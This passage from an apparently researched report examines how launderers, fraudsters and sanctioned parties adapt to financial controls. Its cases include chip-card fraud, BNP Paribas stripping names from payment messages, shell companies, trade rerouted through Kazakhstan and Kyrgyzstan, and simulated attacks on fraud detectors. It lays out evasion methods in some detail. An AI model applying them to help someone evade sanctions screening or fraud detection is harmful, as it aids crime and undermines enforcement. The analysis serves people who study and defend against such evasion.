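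Slutzky and colleagues tested whether launderers had shifted their deposits to other parts of Colombia. If they had, money should still have flowed abroad to the places that launderers favour. But after enforcement tightened, Colombians' holdings in five high-risk places (Guernsey, Jersey, the Isle of Man, Luxembourg and Switzerland) fell by about 37% relative to their holdings in countries that pose a lower risk of laundering.

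This is evidence that launderers did not move to other Colombian banks. It does not show that the laundering stopped, because money that stayed in cash or went into goods would not appear in either set of records. In a footnote, Slutzky and colleagues suggest that launderers may have turned to illegal gold mining. Colombia's comptroller found that 63% of the mining sector was operating illegally in 2011, up from 36% a decade earlier. Much of that rise may have happened before 2010, so it is weak evidence of a response to the rule.

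Some of the lost deposits may also have been legitimate, since a bank under pressure could turn away lawful customers in a drug-trafficking area and the deposit totals would look the same. The rule led banks that relied on deposits from these areas to lend less elsewhere, and sales at small firms that depended on those banks fell by about 9% for each standard deviation of exposure.

### Card fraud after the chip

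Card fraud is the standard example of criminals changing their methods. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, so a copy of the card's magnetic stripe won't work in a chip terminal. The chip doesn't protect online or phone purchases, where a thief needs only the card's details.

Britain introduced chip cards with PINs between 2004 and 2006. The card industry's figures for losses on British cards after the change are in millions of pounds.

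| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Online, phone and mail purchases | 151 | 328 |
| Lost and stolen cards | 115 | 54 |
| Counterfeit cards | 130 | 170 |
| All card fraud | 505 | 610 |

After Britain introduced chip cards, losses on lost and stolen cards halved. Counterfeit losses fell at first, then rose again as criminals used copies of British cards in countries whose terminals still read the magnetic stripe. Losses abroad rose from about £93 million to £230 million over four years. The chip seems to have pushed some fraud to other countries and some to other kinds of purchase. Total losses were lower for only about two years.

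Much of the rise in online and phone fraud might have happened without chip cards. This fraud had already doubled between 2000 and 2004, before most people had a chip card, and it slightly more than doubled in the next four years. Online shopping was growing quickly throughout.

The United States changed later, in October 2015, when the card networks made shops without chip terminals liable for counterfeit fraud. The Federal Reserve's payments study estimated that in-person fraud fell from $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Even if the whole drop had moved online, it would explain only about two-thirds of the rise. Neither country has a comparison group of similar cards that never received a chip, so the figures cannot show how much fraud moved and how much was new.

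### Tricked victims and AI-made documents

Fraudsters can also get past a bank's identity checks by persuading the real customer to make the payment, known in Britain as authorised push payment fraud. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, put losses at about £451 million in 2024, down 2% from the year before, while cases fell 20%. In the first half of 2025, losses were 12% higher than a year earlier and cases were 8% lower, so the average loss per case rose by about 22% (1.12 / 0.92 = 1.22).

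These figures show growth and a change in the mix of cases, but they don't show that a control caused that change. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims, which gives them a reason to stop more payments, and small, routine scams may be easier to stop. Criminals may equally have decided to pursue larger sums, and a count of confirmed cases can't distinguish between these explanations.

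Remote card fraud in Britain is better evidence of adaptation, because criminals kept targeting the same kind of purchase but changed their method. Banks now often ask online shoppers for a one-time passcode. The number of remote card fraud cases rose by about 22% in 2024, and UK Finance attributed much of this to criminals tricking people into revealing their passcodes. The figures don't measure how many of these criminals would otherwise have given up, but stealing a passcode is useful only because banks ask for one.

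In November 2024 FinCEN warned banks that they had been filing more reports of suspected deepfakes since 2023, including driving licences and passports that criminals had altered or created with AI. Some criminals had used these documents to open accounts that received the proceeds of other frauds, so the fakes sometimes pass banks' checks. Reports may have risen because there were more fakes, because staff had learned to look for them, or both.

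It is also unclear whether the fakes are a response to new controls. Criminals forged documents long before AI, and AI has made forgery cheaper. This lowers k, the cost of an attempt in the deterrence condition, so more attempts become worthwhile even if no bank has changed its checks, and fakes could increase without any adaptation. Evidence of adaptation would be a larger rise in AI-made documents at banks that had tightened their checks than at banks that had not, or fakes that clustered in the document types that a checking tool handles badly. The reports that FinCEN described don't allow either comparison.

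### Evaders who leave no record

Each of these studies covers only the evaders who appear in its records, and those who adapt best may be the least likely to appear.

| Control | Measured response | Evaders the records would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on larger cryptocurrency trades | Trades bunch just below the threshold | People who trade privately, or far below the threshold |
| Secret thresholds at a Danish bank | None found | People who stay far below the threshold or use another bank |
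| US orders on house purchases | A fall of about 4%, which could be zero | Companies whose named owner was a stand-in |
| Colombian anti-laundering rules | Deposit growth 1.2 points lower in areas more exposed to drugs | People who kept the money in cash or goods |
| Chip cards | Less fraud in person, more online and abroad | Thieves whose victims never noticed |

The records also seldom track individuals, so when fraud in shops falls and online fraud rises, they usually don't show whether the same thieves switched or the old ones retired while new ones started online. Either would appear in the selection formula as a change in v_i, the share of illicit cases of each type, but an experienced evader can switch within days, whereas a change of generation takes years.

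Most of these controls were public and had known start dates. Banks don't announce when they retrain a detector, so evaders have to discover the change from payments that fail. Only the Danish study examined an unannounced control, and it tested whether launderers had learned fixed thresholds, not how quickly they respond when a detector changes.

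## How sanctioned parties have responded to screening

Sanctions evaders know more about screening than most launderers know about the controls they face, because sanctions lists are public. A listed person can look up which spellings, aliases and companies the authorities have found. Researchers also have better evidence of intent than they can get from deposit totals and fraud counts, which show only that something changed. In the largest cases, banks gave American investigators the results of internal reviews, including emails and meeting notes that show why staff changed a payment.

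### Names removed from payment messages

A dollar payment between two foreign banks normally passes through a bank in the United States. The instructions travel as a message over SWIFT, the network banks use for this, and the American bank's software compares the text of the message with the sanctions lists. The software can match only names that appear in the message.

BNP Paribas, a large French bank, took advantage of this for years. OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* with the bank (2014) describes staff who left sanctioned parties out of messages, or put the bank's own name or a code word in their place. Sometimes the sanctioned customers asked for this, and sometimes employees told colleagues, or the sanctioned banks themselves, what to omit. Staff in Geneva later recalled that following such requests was ordinary practice before 2007. The agreement covers these transfers:

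| Sanctions programme | Period | Transfers | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan | 2005 to 2009 | 2,663 | $8,370m |
| Iran | 2005 to 2012 | 318 | $1,182m |
| Cuba | 2005 to 2012 | 909 | $689m |
| Burma | 2005 to 2009 | 7 | $1.5m |
| All | | 3,897 | $10,243m |

BNP Paribas neither admitted nor denied these allegations in its settlement with OFAC. But it pleaded guilty to a criminal conspiracy charge over the same conduct, agreed to forfeit $8.83 billion and paid a $140 million fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Violate U.S. Economic Sanctions*.

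In one episode in the criminal case, BNP Paribas responded directly to a filter. After American banks blocked some of its Cuban payments in 2006, it removed the references to Cuba and resent the payments as a single lump sum. The U.S. Department of Justice said the bank removed such references "to enable the funds to pass through the U.S. financial system undetected".

In terms of the selection formula, BNP Paribas moved its Cuban payments from a case type that the filters caught to one that they always missed. Dalvi's simulated spammers did the same, but they had to add words and lost something with each one, while the bank only had to leave words out. No name filter can catch a name that has been left out, so the bank didn't need to test which spellings would pass.

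A second method was to use a type of payment that could keep customers' names out of the messages sent through the United States. In a serial payment, one message naming the customers goes from bank to bank, including the American one. In a cover payment, the sender's bank tells the recipient's bank about the customers directly, and a separate message, which at the time didn't have to name them, moves the dollars through the United States. OFAC found that several parts of BNP Paribas tended to use cover payments for sanctioned parties and used serial payments more often for everyone else. Some offices also filled in the field for the originating bank more accurately when that bank was not under sanctions.

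Better name matching would not have caught any of the payments from which the bank had removed the names, because a filter finds no similarity between "Bank of Khartoum" and an empty field, whether its threshold is 80 or 20. Other remedies could work. In November 2009 SWIFT changed what the American bank received by introducing a cover message with fields for the customers' details. BNP Paribas also upgraded its own filter to look for payments from which someone might have removed a sanctioned party. Such a filter can compare a new message with one stopped earlier, as in the Cuban case, but it has nothing to compare when the name was missing from the start.

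BNP Paribas left out the customer's name more often for sanctioned customers, so in principle a missing name was a clue. But American banks also received large numbers of ordinary cover payments that named no customer, and only BNP Paribas had the records to tell them apart.

HSBC, Standard Chartered, ING, Barclays, Credit Suisse and Lloyds TSB had already paid penalties for conduct similar to BNP Paribas's, according to a 2014 article on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' commentary. These cases show that large banks shaped payments to get past a known filter. A miss rate can't be calculated from them, because the 3,897 transfers are only those that investigators later identified, and nobody has published how many sanctioned payments the American filters stopped over the same years.

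They also come from an unusual kind of evader. The people removing the names worked at a bank, knew what the filter compared and could edit the message. An ordinary sanctioned customer of an honest bank can't do this.

### Companies whose names are not on the list

A customer can use a company that is not on any sanctions list. One of BNP Paribas's customers in Paris did so, and the bank's payment messages gave the company's name correctly. The company had an address in Dubai and belonged to an Iranian citizen living in Iran, who controlled a group of eight energy companies. Between November 2008 and November 2012, the bank made 114 transfers worth about $415 million through the United States for the company, and none of the messages mentioned Iran.

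In January 2012 an American bank stopped one of these payments, for $500,000, and asked whether the company had Iranian connections. BNP Paribas passed the question to the company, which denied any. A compliance officer forwarded the denial without looking at the company's file, which contained a handwritten note reading "Iranian ownership". The review failed because it relied on the evader's own answer, and BNP Paribas then made 64 more transfers, worth over $292 million, or about 70% of the total value.

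American law tries to cover such companies through the 50 Percent Rule, but working out whether sanctioned persons own half of a company is harder than it sounds. Suppose Dmitri Volkarev, the invented man on the sanctions list, has a stake in a company that isn't on the list.

| Who owns the company | Does the rule block it? |
|---|---|
| Volkarev 60% | Yes |
| Volkarev 49%, an unlisted cousin 51% | No |
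| Volkarev 25%, another sanctioned person 25%, others 50% | Yes, because OFAC adds the sanctioned shares together |
| A holding company 50%, with Volkarev owning half of the holding company | Yes, although his share of the profits is only a quarter |

The company's name is the same in all four rows, so name matching can't tell them apart. A bank needs recent ownership data, which Deutsche Bank's vendor lacked.

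The rule also gives sanctioned people a public threshold to avoid. Volkarev can move from the first row to the second by selling 11% of the company to his cousin. If people commonly do this, the stakes of listed owners should bunch just below 50% soon after OFAC lists them, as cryptocurrency trades bunched below $1,000. But bunching would not distinguish evasion from compliance, because the share register looks the same whether the sale is real and therefore legal or the cousin is only a stand-in. OFAC therefore tells firms to check that such a sale really took place. British rules also cover companies that a listed person controls without owning more than half. This makes selling shares less useful, though control is harder to find in a register than an ownership percentage.

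### New names after a listing

A listed business can also start again under another name. OFAC listed Garantex, a cryptocurrency exchange with mainly Russian customers, in April 2022, but it kept trading for almost three years. In March 2025, American, German and Finnish authorities seized its web domains. A new exchange, Grinex, soon took on Garantex's customers and their balances. OFAC listed Grinex in August 2025 and described it as Garantex's successor.

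For about five months, then, a bank with a complete list and perfect matching had no entry for Grinex. Fuzzy matching against the old entry would not have helped either. Turning "Garantex" into "Grinex" takes three edits, and the longer name has eight letters, so the simple score from the first section is

1 − 3/8 = 0.63, or a score of 63.

"Guarantee" is two edits away from "Garantex" and has a similarity score of 78. A threshold low enough to catch Garantex's successor would raise alerts on every company named "Guarantee". The movement of customers' funds connected the two exchanges, and public blockchains record much of that movement. A bank or an analyst could therefore have found the link before August 2025 by following transactions, but not by comparing names.

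Iran has done something similar on a larger scale. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury, Iranian banks that can't use the international financial system rely on private companies known as rahbars. The rahbars manage thousands of overseas shell companies, which pay for Iranian imports and collect export payments through accounts at foreign banks. In May 2026 OFAC listed Amin Exchange, an Iranian currency house that it accused of laundering money for listed Iranian banks through front companies in the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, China and Hong Kong, according to Asset Servicing Times' *Iranian shadow banking faces growing crackdown under new sanctions*. A later round covered more than two dozen exchange houses, front companies and key staff, according to the Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Iran’s Global Shadow Banking Networks*.

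Thousands of shell companies are in use, so a round of OFAC designations can leave most of them unlisted, and their owners can register more. To name-screening software, a shell looks like an ordinary trading company until OFAC lists it. After that, even exact matching should catch it, unless the network has already moved its business to another shell. The average recall of a bank's matching software matters much less here than how quickly the authorities find new companies compared with how quickly evaders replace them.

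Suppose a network uses 2,000 shell companies, the authorities list 200 of them a year, and the network takes a week to replace each one. On average, about four of the 2,000 would be out of use (200 × 7/365 = 3.8). If replacement took six months, the average would be 100. Listings may still hurt the network, because banks can freeze any money in a listed company's account, but the number of listed names is a poor measure of the share of the network that banks are blocking.

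### Hidden banks

Some evaders have also hidden from the filter by paying through an unlisted bank. By January 2005, BNP Paribas's Geneva subsidiary had opened dollar accounts for nine banks outside Sudan. When a Sudanese bank wanted to pay in dollars, the subsidiary moved the money on its own books from the Sudanese bank's account to that of one of the nine. It then sent the payment through the United States in the name of the non-Sudanese bank.

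The American bank thus received a real bank's correct name in a message with nothing false or misspelt, so even a perfect matching algorithm would have passed it. The subsidiary's staff in Geneva could see the missing half of the transaction. A compliance officer there warned colleagues in August 2005 that the nine banks' accounts served only to clear dollars for Sudanese banks. The arrangement continued, and between July 2006 and June 2007 BNP Paribas moved about $6.4 billion for sanctioned Sudanese entities, partly in this way. Detectors in Project Aurora did better with data from several banks, but in this case the bank that had the missing data was running the scheme.

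The U.S. Treasury now describes a comparable role for some foreign banks in Iran's payments. In 2026 it estimated that Banque Misr UAE, a bank in the Emirates, processed about $1.8 billion between January 2024 and June 2026 for 103 companies that it described as potentially part of Iranian networks. That averages about $17.5 million per company, or less than $600,000 a month, which would not be unusual for a trading firm.

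On 5 October 2026 OFAC published an alert to foreign banks that do business with Iran or its financial sector. *Foreign banks doing business with Iran face US sanctions without warning* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News, quotes the alert's warning that banks dealing with sanctioned Iranian institutions "could be targeted at any time without advance notification". The alert also covers services to Iranian banks' subsidiaries and branches outside Iran. The main threat is the loss of correspondent accounts, which foreign banks hold at American banks to make dollar payments.

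OFAC updated its public guidance on the same day. According to the text in Mr. Sanctions' *October 5, 2026* (2026), if the Treasury finds that a foreign bank has knowingly engaged in the banned activities, it can impose strict conditions on the bank's American accounts through an order or regulation in the Federal Register. If it bans the accounts, it adds the bank to a separate list, the CAPTA List.

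The alert addresses banks, but the consequences reach their customers. *OFAC Warning Shows CFOs Sanctions Risk Can Hide in the Payment Route* (2026), an article in the trade publication PYMNTS, argues that a company can pay a legitimate supplier and still have the payment stuck because of a bank it never chose, several steps along the payment chain. This is an interpretation of the Treasury's powers, not a report of actual cases.

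A bank on the CAPTA List should be easy to match, because banks have unique codes as well as names. But a filter can find the bank only if the message identifies it at the time of screening, and 39 of Citibank's payments got through because their messages did not. Before the Treasury acts against a bank, no list includes it, so it looks to a screener like any other foreign bank.

The alert may do more through deterrence than through matching. A sanctioned Iranian bank has little left to lose from another failed payment, so its P, the loss on detection in the deterrence condition, is small. A bank in Dubai that depends on dollar accounts has a lot to lose. By threatening the helper instead of the evader, the Treasury raises P for a party the evader needs. It is too early to tell whether banks have left the Iranian business or just added more companies and banks in between. Research on trade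 with Russia gives some indication of how intermediaries respond to such threats.

### Oil tankers

Russian oil exporters have mostly had to get around a price cap rather than sanctions lists. From December 2022, the G7 countries and the EU let their companies ship and insure Russian crude only if it sold at or below the cap, initially $60 a barrel. The cap binds companies in the countries that adopted it, so an exporter that wants to sell for more can use ships and insurers from elsewhere.

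Much of Russia's seaborne crude trade has moved to tankers without insurance from the International Group, the association of mainly Western insurers that covers most of the world's shipping. According to Kyiv School of Economics figures reported by FREE Policy Briefs, only 21% of Russia's seaborne crude travelled on tankers with this insurance in August 2025, compared with 82% of its refined oil products. That month, 155 tankers of the so-called shadow fleet left with Russian oil or oil products, and 86% of them were more than 15 years old.

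The 79% of crude that travelled without this insurance measures displacement to other service providers, not secrecy. Large ships have to broadcast their identity and position by radio, and some tankers switch off the transmitter or send false positions so that observers can't tell where they loaded. But a ship without Western insurance can still broadcast its position accurately for the whole voyage.

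Whether a bank can detect evasion depends on which detail the evader changes. If a listed tanker takes a new name, a filter that compares names may miss it. But every large ship keeps the same seven-digit identification number for life, so a bank that compares those numbers will find the ship under any name. The payment for a cargo, however, may mention neither the ship nor its number. The bank then sees only a buyer and a seller, perhaps both unlisted, and would need shipping documents and tracking data to notice that the stated port of loading doesn't fit the voyage.

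### Goods sent through Russia's neighbours

The best measurements of displacement after sanctions concern ordinary goods. According to *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025), Western export bans covered nearly 40% of the product and country combinations that Russia had been importing before the war. These bans apply to types of goods, such as certain pumps, navigation instruments and X-ray machines. Customs officers check the goods, while banks see mainly the payments.

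*Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) studies monthly exports from the EU and Britain from January 2017 to December 2023, paying particular attention to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. These countries belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross between members with few checks. Exports to all three rose sharply after March 2022, but that alone proves little, since a country's imports can grow for many reasons.

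They therefore used a triple difference, which compares before with after, sanctioned goods with other goods, and these three countries with the rest of the world. Suppose exports of sanctioned goods to Kazakhstan become 2.8 times as large and exports of other goods become twice as large. Sanctioned goods have then risen 40% relative to other goods (2.8 / 2.0 = 1.4). If the same relative rise in the rest of the world was 10%, the rise specific to Kazakhstan is 27% (1.4 / 1.1 = 1.27).

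In the real data, the extra rise was between 20% and 45%, depending on the type of sanctioned goods. The two groups of goods had followed similar trends before the war. *The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023), an earlier version with data to the end of 2022, reported an extra rise of 30% and found that new supply routes took about two to four months to emerge. That is much faster than the 18 months Colombian launderers took, probably because the export bans ended the traders' old business at once.

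Some of the extra exports never reached the country listed on their paperwork. Goods for Central Asia often cross Russia by land. Chupilkin and colleagues compared what the EU and Britain recorded as exports with what the three countries recorded as imports. For a typical product, the two figures were nearly equal until 2021. In 2022 the ratio of imports to exports dropped by more than 40 percentage points, and more than $2 billion of trade went missing in each of 2022 and 2023. Missing goods made up about half of the abnormal exports. The gap was wider for sanctioned goods, though unsanctioned goods went missing too.

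The gap between recorded German exports and recorded Kazakh imports is stronger evidence of evasion than the rise in exports. Kazakh demand could explain a rise in exports of German machinery, but not goods that Kazakhstan never recorded as arriving. The gap was about a tenth as large for other neutral countries bordering the customs union, probably because border officials there record goods as they leave the union. The traders seem to have favoured the route that left the fewest records.

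Traders made less use of false product labels. A trader can declare a banned product as a similar legal one, such as an industrial X-ray machine as a dental one. If many had done so, exports of the similar legal goods to Russia should have held up or risen. Instead they fell more than exports of unrelated goods, so Chupilkin and colleagues concluded that false labels did not play an important part overall. Their comparison could miss false labels on a few valuable products.

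How much of the lost trade did all this replace? The extra exports to the three countries came to only about 10% of the fall in direct exports of sanctioned goods to Russia, although the share was high for hundreds of individual products. Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2024), in *Decision to leave*, looked at the other end of the journey, using Russian import records that include trademarks. The share of imports under Western trademarks fell from around 50% to around 35%. In the slides for that study, Chupilkin and colleagues divide up the replacement. For every $100 of lost Western trade,

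- industrial and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) under the trademarks of neutral countries replaced $23 to $39
- Western-branded goods sold by intermediaries in neutral countries replaced a further $20
- $41 to $57 was not replaced in either way.

The 20% and the 10% from the export data measure different routes. The Russian records cover only imports from outside the customs union, so they leave out goods that came through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Of the two kinds of replacement in the list, only sales of Western-branded goods get Western goods past the bans. A Chinese firm that sells its own pumps to Russia has replaced a Western supplier without evading sanctions, unless the firm itself is sanctioned. Counting every restored import as evasion would therefore overstate how often evaders beat the controls.

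Russia also paid more for its imports, whose price index rose by 15.7% between the first and second quarters of 2022 after years of moderate growth, according to *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025). Non-sanctioning countries fully replaced the lost exports of a third of sanctioned products and two-thirds of the strategic ones. Switching to more expensive countries doesn't explain the price rise, since the new sources were cheaper on average. The 15.7% covers all imports in a quarter when war disrupted trade generally, so it doesn't measure the price of evasion. If it did, it would correspond to k, the cost of an attempt, and buyers of weapons components would probably pay it readily.

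Banks' name screening had little chance of detecting trade rerouted through third countries. When a trading company in Kyrgyzstan pays a German machine maker, neither is likely to be on a list, and the payment message contains little information about the goods, so a better matching algorithm wouldn't help. Banks know much more when they provide trade finance, such as a letter of credit, in which the bank promises to pay the seller once it receives proof of shipment. Chupilkin and colleagues found that rerouting was significantly weaker for products that usually rely on such finance, and they take this as a sign that banks can help to enforce trade sanctions. But these products may also be harder to reroute for other reasons, such as their size or the need for servicing by the manufacturer, so the comparison can't show how many shipments the banks stopped.

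Traders responded when the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023 and extended the restriction to industrial goods that June. The extra exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries began to shrink, and missing trade fell somewhat for dual-use goods relative to others. Chupilkin and colleagues also credit the growing threat of American and European action against intermediaries, the same kind of pressure that OFAC's 2026 alert applies to banks. The fall was gradual, and sanctioned goods were still arriving in abnormal amounts at the end of 2023. The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia's Wartime Trade* relays a report that shipments to Russia of some of the goods most useful for weapons rose again in 2025 from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan. That report is weaker evidence than the trade studies, because a rise in a few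 products over one year may reflect higher demand, new routes or better records.

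## How detectors perform when the attacker adapts

Field records rarely show how evaders respond to a new detector, but researchers can simulate their responses in experiments. They take a detector that scores well on ordinary test data, let a simulated attacker choose cases to get past it, and measure again how many it misses. The result depends heavily on the threat model, the researchers' description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

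### An attack on bank transfers

In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020) tested evasion attacks using real data from an Italian university's banking partner, with about 549,000 online transactions from 2012–13 and 471,000 from 2014–15. The data contained no frauds, so the team worked with bank staff to add synthetic ones, modelled on account takeovers, until frauds made up about 1% of transactions.

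The team trained five detectors on the newer data and also tested BankSealer, a system the bank already used. Their simulated attacker controlled victims' accounts through malware or phishing, could see a month of each victim's transactions, and could choose the amount and time of each fraudulent transfer. In the basic version, the attacker knew nothing about the bank's detector but had the older data, used that data to build a stand-in detector, and sent only the transfers that the stand-in passed. The bank flagged the riskiest 1% of transactions, about as many as its analysts could check.

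The attacker had three plans for each victim: 20 transfers of €2,500, 10 of €10,000, or 5 of €15,000. The ranges in the table cover all three plans.

| Detector | Accuracy on ordinary frauds | Recall on ordinary frauds | Attacker's frauds that passed | Victims with at least one fraud detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 96.2% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| XGBoost | 99.6% | 93.6% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
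| Active learning | 99.5% | 89.7% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 99.5% | 86.7% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression | 98.9% | 46.2% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| BankSealer | 98.4% | 11.5% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, missed 3.8% of the ordinary synthetic frauds but about 60% of the attacker's. This weakness was not apparent from its 99.7% accuracy, because only about 1% of the transactions were frauds.

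The random forest was still the best choice under two of the three plans. Under the plan with the smallest transfers, it missed 63% of the frauds, while the active-learning detector, which learns from analysts' verdicts on the cases it ranks as most suspicious, missed 54%.

Lower down the table, the ordinary test was a poor guide to how detectors ranked against the attacker. BankSealer had by far the worst recall on the ordinary test because the team kept the bank's own settings, which mainly treated foreign transactions as suspicious. But when the attacker sent transfers of €15,000, BankSealer let 75% through, while the neural network let 88% through. A bank that had replaced BankSealer with the neural network would have caught far more ordinary frauds but fewer of this attacker's.

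### What the pass rate counts

The 60–63% for the random forest needs two qualifications. The attacker discarded many frauds before the bank's detector could examine them, and a fraudster who gets one transfer through may still be caught on the next. The table gives the random forest's results, counted in different ways, for the plan with 20 small transfers per victim.

| What is counted | Result |
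|---|---|
| Frauds the attacker sent (average over victims) | 63% passed |
| Frauds the attacker planned | about 37% passed |
| Money the attacker tried to move | about 28% got through |
| Victims | 7% had no fraud detected |

The attacker sent only 58.5% of the planned frauds, and 63% of those succeeded, so about 37% of the planned frauds succeeded. The bank lost nothing on the frauds the attacker discarded, so the detector prevented some theft without flagging anything. The attacker obtained €0.65 million of the roughly €2.34 million it tried to move, or about 28%. This share is probably lower than 37% because the 63% is an average over victims, in which someone who received two fraudulent transfers counts as much as someone who received eighteen.

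The last row matters most to a fraudster who fears being caught. Under the plan with five large transfers, the chance of completing an attack on a victim without any detection rose to 32%. Carminati and colleagues considered this too dangerous for a real criminal. The deterrence condition, however, depends on what the fraudster loses after detection, and one who is abroad and has already moved the money may lose little.

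The same results suggest that misses were concentrated among certain victims. Against the neural network, the attacker sent each victim an average of 11.7 small transfers, and 85% passed. If each transfer had passed or failed independently, the detector would have flagged at least one for about 85% of victims (1 − 0.85^11.7 = 0.85). The actual figure was 44%. Some victims received more transfers than others, but this can't explain the whole gap. Even if the attacker had sent all 20 transfers to 58.5% of victims and none to the rest, a detector with independent misses would have flagged at least one transfer for 56% of victims.

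### Customers whose accounts are easier to attack

In *FRAUDability*, Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of error concentration directly, with data from a real shopping site. They simulated a fraudster who used data on some customers' purchases to predict the accounts where the site's detector would miss the most fraud. The fraudster made purchases either from the 100 accounts that looked easiest or from accounts picked at random. The table gives the share of fraudulent purchases that went undetected when the fraudster had data on 1,921 customers.

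| How the fraudster designed the purchases | Random accounts | Accounts predicted to be easiest |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 24% | 38% |
| To match the customer's expected spending | 36% | 58% |
| With a machine-learning attack | 93% | 98–99% |

By choosing which accounts to use, the fraudster raised the miss rate by more than half for the two cruder kinds of purchase, without changing the purchases. The selection formula describes this effect, with customers as the case types. The detector already caught few purchases in the machine-learning attack, so the choice of account hardly mattered there. Even with data on only 320 customers, the fraudster could raise the miss rate for random purchases from 24% to between 29% and 32%.

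The easy accounts tended to belong to customers whose legitimate purchases varied a lot, which gives a detector of unusual behaviour less to compare with. The site could make the same predictions about its own customers and ask for more proof of identity where its detector is weak.

Doytshman and colleagues tested only the site's unusually active customers, the 6,405 of 556,256 who had made at least 30 purchases. The detector looked for unusual behaviour and was not trained on labelled frauds. A detector trained on past frauds might be weak on different accounts, or on fewer.

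### Learning from declined cards

Most research on fooling AI models concerns images, and its methods transfer badly to card fraud. Someone attacking an image classifier can see and change every pixel, must keep the changes too small for a person to notice, and can often query the model thousands of times at little cost. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) explains how card fraud differs. Analysts look at only a few flagged payments, so a fraud doesn't have to look ordinary to a person. But every query is a real payment, and the fraudster may lose a card by making it. The fraudster also usually can't see the history of the card and the shop's terminal, which the detector uses.

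Carminati and colleagues tried three attack methods of the kind used on images. Two evaded a neural network more than 98% of the time, but only 16% of the altered frauds also evaded a random forest trained on the same data. The methods changed summaries of a customer's past behaviour, and there may be no real payment that would produce the altered versions.

FRAUD-RLA is a program that starts with no data and learns by reinforcement learning. It tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward, here a payment that the detector accepts. The researchers tested it on simulated card payments, on about 250,000 real European card payments from 2013, and on artificial clusters of points. They balanced the data sets so that frauds were not rare, and paired each machine-learning detector with a rule that rejected extreme values. The table gives the program's average success over its first 300, 1,000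 and 4,000 frauds.

| Data and detector | Recall on ordinary frauds | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated payments, fraudster sets every detail: random forest | 82% | 15% | 37% | 75% |
| The same: neural network | 81% | 72% | 86% | 89% |
| Simulated payments, card and terminal history hidden: random forest | 82% | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| The same: neural network | 81% | 80% | 93% | 97% |
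| Real payments, half the details hidden and a quarter fixed: random forest | 91% | 46% | 57% | 64% |
| The same: neural network | 90% | 88% | 94% | 96% |

On the simulated payments, the random forest and the neural network had the same accuracy (89%) and F1 (0.88). When the history was hidden, which is more realistic, the program got 28% of its frauds past the random forest and 97% past the neural network. The difference was greater on the easiest artificial data set, where both detectors classified the ordinary test cases perfectly. With half the details hidden and a quarter fixed, the program succeeded 3% of the time against the random forest and 96% against the neural network.

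A bank comparing these detectors on F1 would have had no reason to prefer either. Random forests also held up best overall among Carminati's detectors, so the results of two independent experiments are consistent, though neither shows why random forests held up better or whether the pattern would hold for much larger models.

The publisher of the real payment data had transformed the original details into anonymous mixtures to protect customers, so nobody could tell which ones a fraudster would control. The researchers chose these at random, which made the test less realistic. They also say FRAUD-RLA is no immediate threat to real systems, because those have features that the simulation left out, such as limits on how often a card can be used.

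### Attacks on payment networks

Launderers may be able to fool a detector by changing whom they pay. This matters for graph neural networks, which did well in Project Aurora because they learn from the pattern of payments between accounts. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) tested them against an attacker who can redirect payments to other accounts but can't change the senders, amounts or dates.

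The performance measure here is PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages a detector's precision across all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 100%, and one that ranks cases at random scores about the same as the share of illicit cases. A fall in PR-AUC means the detector has become worse at ranking illicit cases above innocent ones. That fall can't be converted into a miss rate without the bank's threshold.

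The first test used synthetic networks of 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 payments. The detector had to recognise 11 patterns, some of which resemble laundering schemes. When the attacker redirected 10% of the payments, average PR-AUC fell from 99% to 80%. Detection of money that returned to its starting account after five or six payments fell from nearly perfect to below 60%, while detection of some other patterns changed much less. Because the errors were concentrated in particular patterns, the average understates how well an evader who knew the weak ones could do.

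In that test the attacker could redirect anyone's payments, which no launderer can do. A second, more realistic test used two sets of synthetic bank payments, one with 5.1 million transactions, about 0.1% of them illicit, and one with 6.9 million, about 0.05% of them illicit. The attacker could redirect only illicit payments, and only to accounts already involved in laundering.

PR-AUC fell by less than 5% when the attacker redirected up to 5% of the illicit payments, and by as much as a fifth when the attacker redirected more, up to half of them. Random redirection did much less harm, so the damage came mostly from choosing which payments to move and where. With a second type of network, redirecting half of the illicit payments lowered PR-AUC by only about 3% on one data set but by about 24% on the other.

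### Training on attacks

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own detector during training and teach it to classify the altered cases correctly. In the pattern test, Heijmans and colleagues used it to raise PR-AUC under the 10% attack from 80% to about 88%, recovering roughly two-fifths of the performance lost to the attack, with almost no loss on unaltered networks. Training on attacks that redirected only 0.5% of payments gave most of the benefit.

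Adversarial training worked better on the bank payments. A detector trained on attacks that redirected 20% of the illicit payments lost no more performance when a targeted attack redirected 50% of them than the undefended detector lost to random redirection. The training changed scores on unaltered data by at most 1.3 percentage points. A detector trained on attacks that redirected 10% was less robust, and its performance kept falling as the attacker redirected more than that.

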